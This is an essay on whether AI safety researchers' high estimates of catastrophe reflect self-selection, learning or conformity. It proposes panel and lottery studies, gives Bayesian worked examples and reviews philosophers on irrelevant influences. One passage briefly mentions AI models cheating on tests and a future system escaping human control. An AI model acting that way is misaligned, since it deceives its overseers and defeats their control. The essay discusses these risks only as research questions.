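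To measure what people believed before they entered the field, an analyst could take everyone who gave a probability of AI catastrophe on a particular forum in 2019 and find out who later went into AI safety, with the rest as the comparison group. Coders who don't know what became of each person could sort vaguer statements into rough categories. This is better than the usual method of picking a well-known researcher and looking for old posts, which finds people who wrote a lot and went on to succeed.

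Even then, the method only covers people who cared enough about AI risk to write about it. They had probably met the arguments already, which would make selection look larger than it was. The method also works only if people wrote what they thought and the old question resembled the new one, and that resemblance was already doubtful for a writer as careful as Paul Christiano. Individuals have checked themselves against old notes and worksheets, but nobody has published a systematic study.

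Application forms are the most promising archive, because they include the people who didn't get in. MATS has the risk rankings of 2,199 applicants from 2026. It could ask all of them to rank the same risks again in 2028, and see whether the people who went into safety work had moved closer to its reference order than the others. But someone can rank loss of human control first and still think it has a 1% chance of happening, so the rankings don't show how likely applicants think each risk is. Applicants also had an incentive to give the ranking they thought MATS wanted. MATS could deal with both problems by adding a question about probability to the next form and hiding the answer from whoever chooses the fellows.

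### One complete study

A single study could combine a panel with a lottery, and would run for about six years.

1. Over one year, several introductory courses on AI safety invite applicants to join the study until 2,000 have agreed. MATS alone had 2,200 applicants in one round, so this number looks within reach.
2. Before anyone sees the reading list, a university team from outside the field records each person's risk estimate, their view of the priority AI risk deserves, and how much they have already heard about it. The courses never see the answers.
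3. Among applicants who qualify and agree to a lottery, 350 start at once and 350 start six months later.
4. Just before the later group starts, all 700 answer the same questions again.
5. The team surveys all 2,000 every year for five years, whatever they are doing, and uses public job histories to record who has entered or left the field.
6. On the same dates, 500 AI researchers who work on other things answer the same questions, so that the team can see how far events have moved everyone.
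7. The team publishes its definitions and planned analysis before the first follow-up.

The sample of 350 per group allows for incomplete course uptake and nonresponse. Detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 251 people per group if everyone follows their assignment and replies. If the share taking the course differs by only 70 percentage points between the groups, the requirement rises to 513, and if a fifth of participants also don't reply, it rises to 641. Adjusting for a baseline measure that has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome reduces it to 327.

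At $50 per survey, the amount AI Impacts paid, payments would total at most $785,000. Two full-time staff for six years at $120,000 a year each would add $1.44 million, bringing the total to about $2.2 million. These are rough assumptions, and the salaries are the most likely to be wrong. The lottery alone would need one person for a year and two surveys of 700 people. It would cost about $190,000 and have a result within eighteen months.

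Applicants must know that chance may decide when they start, and must be able to refuse the lottery without losing their chance of a place. Delaying an introductory course by six months does little harm. Losing a fellowship could deprive somebody of a career, so any fellowship lottery should cover only the borderline places. Some people in the field expect AI to become dangerous within a few years and would object to any delay. Their objection is strongest where selectors can reliably identify the better applicants, and the MATS figures suggest that they can't do this near the cutoff.

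Risk estimates are also sensitive personal information. An employer who prefers worried recruits could use a low estimate against an applicant, and a company might not like to see a high one from its own staff. Only the university team should hold the names, and reassigned employees should be able to ignore the survey without their managers finding out. Researchers would need the applicants' permission to reuse old application forms, because the applicants supplied that information to win a place. No ethical study can randomly assign people to a career in AI safety, so evidence about the effect of decades in the field will have to come from the panel.

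### What each explanation predicts

The table is based on the assumptions that other researchers say 5% throughout, that safety researchers say 25% after five years, and that in the mixed case selection and belief change each produce half the gap in log-odds. If events change everyone's estimates, the team would first subtract the change among the 500 outside researchers.

| Measurement | Selection alone | Belief change alone | Half of each |
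|---|---|---|---|
| Future entrants' estimate at first contact | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Other applicants' estimate at first contact | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Entrants' estimate five years later | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Course group compared with waiting group after six months | No difference | Course group higher | Course group higher, by less |
| People who entered and then left | Same estimate as at the start | Higher than at the start | Slightly higher than at the start |
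| Staff whom an employer moved into safety work, compared with colleagues | No difference | Higher | Higher, by less |

Of the designs in the table, the course lottery is the most likely to mislead. A course might not change people's estimates of the risk even if years of working with worried colleagues would raise them. Similar estimates among lottery winners and losers would therefore support selection only if the estimates of entrants in the panel study also stay the same over time.

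High starting estimates among future entrants are also ambiguous, because course applicants have usually heard something about AI risk already. The baseline therefore includes a question about prior exposure. If future entrants who had heard almost nothing about AI risk still gave much higher estimates than other newcomers to the topic, they were worried before they learned much about it. If only the well-read entrants gave higher estimates, their earlier reading may have persuaded them.

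The lottery also makes it possible to identify people like the 900 persuadable researchers in the earlier example. Suppose the course raises estimates by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, but the estimates of people who later enter the field rise by a full standard deviation over the same six months. The arguments would then have changed the entrants' minds, while most of the other applicants heard the same arguments and barely changed their estimates.

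## What each explanation implies for the weight the field's worry deserves

If the six-year study found that AI safety researchers were worried before they started the first reading, many critics would consider the question settled. They would say that people who fear AI take jobs that involve worrying about it, so the field's high risk estimates reflect who joins it rather than how dangerous AI is.

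Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Selection produced the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers.
2. Selection would have filled the field with worried people whether the risk was high or low.
3. If people would have held an opinion whatever the truth, the fact that they hold it is no evidence.

The conclusion is that outsiders should disregard the field's estimates and go by what other AI researchers think.

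A panel and a lottery could test whether selection produced the gap, but suppose here that it did. The argument that the researchers' worry is then not evidence correctly assumes that an observation supports one possibility over another only if it was more likely under that one, which is why nobody learns anything from a smoke alarm that rings all day. But it wrongly claims that worried people would have filled the field whether or not AI is dangerous. The researchers would have agreed with one another either way, but the number of them would have been different.

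### A hundred people judge the case

Suppose 100 people each assess the arguments for AI catastrophe without talking to anyone. If the risk is high, say 30%, the arguments have a 20% chance of convincing each person. If it is low, say 2%, they have a 10% chance, since mistaken arguments still convince some people. Everyone who is convinced goes to work in AI safety, nobody else does, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. Selection then explains the whole gap in worry between the field and everyone else.

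If only people already convinced of the risk enter the field, a survey of entrants would find them all convinced even if the risk were 2%. Their agreement therefore gives an outsider no information about the size of the risk, however many entrants there are.

But the number who entered does. If 20 of the 100 did, the odds in favour of high risk change by a factor of

(0.20/0.10)²⁰ × (0.80/0.90)⁸⁰ ≈ 85

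Finding a convinced person is twice as likely if the risk is high, and finding an unconvinced one is slightly less likely. If only 10 entered, the same formula favours low risk by about 39 to 1. Fifteen is the smallest number of entrants that favours high risk. An outsider who first thought high and low risk equally likely, and so put the risk at 16%, should raise that to almost 30% on learning that 20 entered, or lower it to below 3% on learning that 10 did.

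Those odds are far too strong for real life, because people read the same few books, take the same courses and talk to their friends. Suppose the 100 people form groups of five whose members always reach the same verdict. Then there are 20 separate verdicts, and the 20 convinced people count as four of them. The odds fall to 2⁴ × (8/9)¹⁶, or about 2.4.

| How people reached their verdicts | 20 of 100 convinced | 10 of 100 convinced |
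|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | 85 to 1 for high risk | 39 to 1 for low risk |
| Groups of five that always agree | 2.4 to 1 for high risk | 2.1 to 1 for low risk |
| Groups of ten that always agree | 1.6 to 1 for high risk | 1.4 to 1 for low risk |

With groups of five, the outsider who started at 16% ends at about 22% or 11%. If Sempere is right that organisations mostly spread arguments for one side, the evidence is weaker still, because everyone could have been misled by missing the same objection.

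Two numbers in the example are unknown in reality. One is how many people considered the arguments and walked away. Nobody has counted them, and people who give up after one essay, like the readers in Trammell's model, leave no record. The other is the share of people the arguments would convince if the risk were low. Old warnings that experts debated and events later settled might give the best estimate of that share. If one informed person in five tends to believe an alarming forecast that turns out false, then finding that one in five believes this one is not a reason to worry.

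The surveys of AI authors come closest to covering all AI researchers, since AI Impacts invited people whether or not they worked on safety. In December 2024, half of the respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%. Worried people choosing safety work can't explain that figure, because few of the respondents work in the field. That choice explains only how far the field's high estimates exceed those of a broad sample of researchers.

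### Judgement and temperament

In the example, the truth about AI affected how many people the arguments convinced. Selection by temperament weakens that connection. Suppose that 10 people in every 100 are so prone to worry that any frightening argument persuades them, and that the arguments persuade about 11% of the rest if the risk is high and 5.6% if it is low. The arguments then convince about 20% of people overall if the risk is high and 15% if it is low. Twenty entrants are therefore only 2.5 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low, even if everyone judged the arguments independently. If 20 people in every 100 are that prone to worry and the arguments persuade nobody else, twenty entrants are equally likely in either case, and the critics' premise is entirely true.

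Traits other than anxiety, such as a taste for speculative reasoning or a dislike of large technology companies, would have the same effect if they led people to believe the case for worry whether or not it is sound.

Selection for good judgement instead makes the field's worry stronger evidence. People may enter the field because they follow long arguments well, or because they understood early how fast AI was improving. Medical schools also select their students, and patients don't trust doctors less for it, because the schools look for qualities that make a doctor's opinion better.

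A survey could help tell judgement from temperament by asking both groups about risks with known frequencies, such as fatal accidents in various occupations. If safety researchers overestimate those too, they are probably just more fearful. Records of past forecasts would also help, although the best-known evidence of that kind counts against the field. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, who had qualified by forecasting other questions accurately, thought extinction from AI much less likely than the AI experts did. Their records come mostly from questions that were resolved quickly, so it is unclear how far their skill extends to an unprecedented catastrophe.

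### The same objection to other fields

Most people who go into climate science presumably already care about the climate, and most who go into biosecurity (the prevention of epidemics and biological attacks) already think pandemics are a serious problem. If a field were discredited because worried people chose to enter it, outsiders should ignore these researchers too, along with most people who study poverty, war or cancer.

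This is a good reply to anyone who thinks selection alone refutes a field's conclusions, but it doesn't show that AI safety deserves as much trust as climate science. Thermometers and ice cores give the same readings whoever collects them, so a sceptic who joined climate science would have to explain the same record. Where no such check exists, people do discount the specialists. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, for example, but few atheists would take that as strong evidence that God exists.

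AI safety resembles climate science on some questions and philosophy of religion on others. A hostile researcher can check whether today's models cheat on tests by running the tests, but predicting whether a future system will escape human control requires judgement about machines that don't exist yet. So an outsider can accept the field's reports about current models and still discount its estimates of extinction. Biosecurity has the same split, because researchers can roughly estimate the frequency of natural pandemics from history but have almost no historical data on engineered ones.

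### Other AI researchers as the yardstick

The critics also advise going by other AI researchers instead, but selection has shaped that group too. Of the 100 people in the example, the 80 who stayed out would all say the risk was low even if it were high. An outsider who discounts the 20 for having sorted themselves, and then adopts the view of the 80, is still making the mistake of relying on a self-selected group.

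The sorting is probably weaker among real AI developers, since most people who don't build AI have reasons other than fear. In the earlier invented example, students who avoided AI research lowered the profession's mean by 0.33 in log-odds, while selection alone put the safety field's mean 1.88 above the pool it came from. The second shift is almost six times as large. Selection is therefore a reason for a large correction to the safety researchers' figure and a small one to the developers'.

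Developers may also have a financial reason to think their work is safe. That doesn't make a low estimate of the risk wrong, any more than fear makes a high one wrong. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines when people can fairly dismiss someone's word as biased. As his title suggests, an outsider who dismisses it may be biased too.

### What a researcher should make of her own history

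Suppose a safety researcher puts the risk at 25%. She first heard the arguments because a friend happened to invite her to a reading group. Without the invitation, she would have gone into machine translation and would now say 5%. Should this lower her confidence in her estimate?

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) distinguishes two meanings of "because", the cause of a belief and the grounds for it. His memory that his friend Tom's new baby is named Owen is both the cause of his belief that the baby is a boy and his grounds for it. "You only believe in AI risk because a friend invited you" gives a cause but no grounds. The invitation has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so philosophers call it an irrelevant influence.

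The standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that Harvard philosophers mostly rejected, though both groups knew the same arguments. He would presumably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and he found that disturbing.

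Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks the right response depends on how the influence worked. If Oxford led Cohen to break his own standards, for instance by accepting weak arguments because his teachers made them, he should be less confident. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Oxygen deprivation can make bad reasoning feel fine, so she should doubt the calculation even if it happens to be correct. But if Oxford gave Cohen different standards, which he then applied perfectly, Elga thinks that learning this gives him no special reason for doubt. He may feel uneasy, but only because the case reminds him of the general worry that a consistent set of opinions can still be wrong.

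Both kinds of influence are plausible in AI safety. Elga suggests that people are worse at catching errors in reasoning their intellectual friends endorse, and a team that agrees about catastrophe could miss errors for this reason. But researchers may also acquire new standards. Someone trained in machine learning may at first trust a claim only after an experiment confirms it, then learn in a safety group to give weight to careful reasoning about systems nobody has built. If she applies her new standards well, Elga would let her keep her 25%.

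Schechter, replying to Elga, begins from the more natural thought that a belief with an irrelevant cause doesn't reflect the evidence alone, and so deserves less confidence. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to explain when that thought is right. In one of her cases, you read some data in an experiment and leave convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly people. You then learn by email that the experimenters had secretly primed half the participants to interpret the data that way. You can't reply that the therapy works and that you were therefore lucky to escape the priming, because that assumes the claim in doubt.

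Vavova's rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, where the reason must be independent of the belief and the arguments for it. White rejects a stricter rule, which would require an independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken, because it would undermine nearly everything people believe. Vavova agrees that this rule is too strict, but thinks that White and Elga overlooked her milder one. She also disagrees with White's view that learning about an irrelevant influence is disturbing only because it reveals disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but his subjects would still have reason to doubt themselves.

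Under Vavova's rule, the safety researcher can't defend her 25% by pointing to the arguments that persuaded her. She has to ask whether, leaving those arguments aside, she considers the reading group a worse place to think about AI than the translation lab. If she rates them equally, she should lower her confidence, because two equally good places wouldn't produce such different answers unless something had gone wrong in at least one of them. She could keep her estimate if she knew that large salaries or a charismatic boss distorted opinion more at the lab. Similarly, Vavova says Cohen could keep his view if he knew that Harvard's leading philosopher was far more charismatic than Oxford's.

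Vavova gives no formula for the size of the revision, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an even chance that her group, rather than the evidence, produced her 25% estimate, and that she would otherwise say 5%. Weighting the two estimates by those odds gives 15%. If she puts the chance that her group produced the estimate at 30%, the result is 19%, and at 70% it is 11%.

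The philosophers are mainly asking what the believer herself should think. An outsider hasn't adopted her standards and has no belief to defend, so Elga's permission to say "I got lucky" doesn't help. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) has a more useful principle. If you defer completely to an adviser, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence. So an outsider who defers in this way to a researcher, and who has read the field's selection history when she has never thought about it, should go by the estimate she would give after taking that history into account, not the one she gives now.

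### When a change of mind counts as evidence

Suppose the study found the opposite, that entrants began with estimates of 5% and the work raised them to 25%. Defenders of the field would call this learning, and critics would call it indoctrination. An outsider can decide between them by asking whether the estimates would have risen as much if the risk were low. Colleagues who all say 25% will pull a newcomer towards 25% whatever AI is like, but tests of new models would raise the newcomer's estimate only if the results were worrying.

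Jan Leike says test results first alarmed him and later reassured him. Erik Jenner admits that his own change of view could have come from either learning or conformity.

Even when researchers became worried because of what they learned, an outsider shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If a public report raised a researcher's estimate of the risk, an outsider who has read the report already has that evidence and shouldn't update again on hearing that the researcher did. The researcher's estimate adds something only where it rests on things the outsider can't easily see, such as unpublished test results or years of failed attempts at a problem. An outsider also shouldn't treat ten colleagues who changed their minds because of one report as ten pieces of evidence.

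### A rise that people can see coming

Carlsmith's rule is that nobody should expect their own estimate to rise on average. This gives a way to check for indoctrination without judging anyone's reasons. A rise can still be likely if a smaller chance of a larger fall balances it.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines a person who is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, even though it will probably rise to 50% later. Carlsmith thinks that people instead rely on gut feeling, before they can picture the model. They might guess that a scary smart model would bring their estimate to only 20%, which gives 18% today. When the model arrives and frightens them, they jump to 50%. They already thought such a model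 was likely, so their earlier estimate of 18% was too low.

He found the same error behind the 5% in his own report, which also gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by 2070. Together, those figures meant that if such systems were built, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out well. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that.

The same rule applies to someone about to join the field. Suppose her estimate is 5%, and she has noticed that four out of five earlier recruits who started at 5% ended at 25%, while the others fell to 2%. If she expects the same odds for herself, her average future estimate is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 20%. Either she should raise her estimate to 20% now, before doing any of the work, or she must think that something other than evidence moved the recruits.

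Carlsmith illustrates the second possibility with a fear of flying. A passenger who knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on board shouldn't raise her estimate of the risk while she is still at home. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more. Elga's principle about advisers also covers future selves, and it too applies only when a person would defer to that self's judgement. A recruit who expects her colleagues to wear her down has no reason to defer to her future self.

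The field has a saying that people worry more the more they think about AI risk. Anyone who believes this, and thinks the extra worry is justified, should already be more worried. The saying therefore can't stay true of open-minded newcomers for long unless they keep starting with too little worry or keep giving in to pressure. In the Harvard audience, the ten self-described experts became slightly less worried, which is at least what one would expect of people who had finished adjusting.

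A single surprise can raise a whole group's estimates, so the suspicious pattern would be for several intakes in a row to join after the previous intake's rise was known, and then to raise their own estimates by more than people outside the field did.

### A test that needs only the estimates

Averages can miss other problems. A researcher whose estimate follows the mood of the office could swing up and down for years and finish where she began. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a statistical test that can detect this. It compares two quantities:

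- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate, so a rise from 10% to 28% adds 0.18², or 0.032.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the estimate. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

If a person responds correctly to evidence, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain. In the table, three invented groups of entrants all start at 10%, where uncertainty is 0.09.

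| What happens to the group | Average estimate at the end | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter rise to 28%, the rest fall to 4% | 10% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Three quarters rise to 28%, the rest fall to 4% | 22% | 0.025 | −0.071 |
| Everyone goes from 10% to 28% and back, twice | 10% | 0.130 | 0 |

The group in the top row passes. The entrants in the middle row changed their views and became less certain. One person might do that by bad luck, but a large group shouldn't on average. The entrants in the bottom row would pass a check on averages, but their views moved more than all their initial uncertainty could justify.

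The test suits AI risk well because it uses only the estimates. An analyst doesn't need to know what evidence people saw or wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Yearly answers from a panel of people entering the field would be enough.

The test has weaknesses here, though. It counts careless answers as movement, so somebody who types 10% one year and 15% the next without learning anything adds 0.0025. Five such changes add 0.0125, more than the movement of the well-behaved group. This is another reason to ask some participants the same question twice within a fortnight. If entrants all react to the same news, a hundred of them are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred, so the group can fail by bad luck. The test also barely detects steady drift among people near 50%, because uncertainty hardly changes there.

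Failing the test wouldn't prove conformity either, because people can misread evidence without their colleagues' influence. Augenblick and Rabin connect failing it to four common psychological biases. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

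Safety researchers see a lot of weak evidence, because their job includes reading about odd results and minor incidents. Suppose ten such items should each multiply a researcher's odds of catastrophe by 1.05, but she multiplies them by 1.10 each time. If she starts at 10%, she ends at 22% instead of 15%. She might also underreact to strong evidence, in which case she would change her estimate too little after a decisive result, good or bad.

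### How an outsider should adjust

All of these influences probably affect researchers, so an outsider has to decide how much of the gap between her risk estimate and the field's to attribute to each. Suppose she puts the risk at 5% and the field puts it at 25%, a gap of 1.85 in log-odds. If she thinks a quarter of the gap comes from evidence that researchers have and she lacks, she should move to about 8%, or to about 12% if she thinks half of it does. The table gives the adjustment for each explanation taken alone.

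| Explanation | What the field's high estimates show | How an outsider should adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on judgement | The case convinced some capable people | Ignore the entrants' agreement. Move up if the case convinced a larger share of capable assessors than a false alarm would, and down if it convinced a smaller one. |
| Selection on temperament | Worried people take worrying jobs | Leave the estimate where it was, and judge the arguments without counting heads. |
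| Learning | The work produced reasons that could have pointed the other way | Move towards the researchers' estimates, up or down, as far as they rest on evidence not already counted. |
| Conformity | What colleagues in the field think | Treat each close-knit team as one opinion, and prefer the estimates people gave before they joined. |
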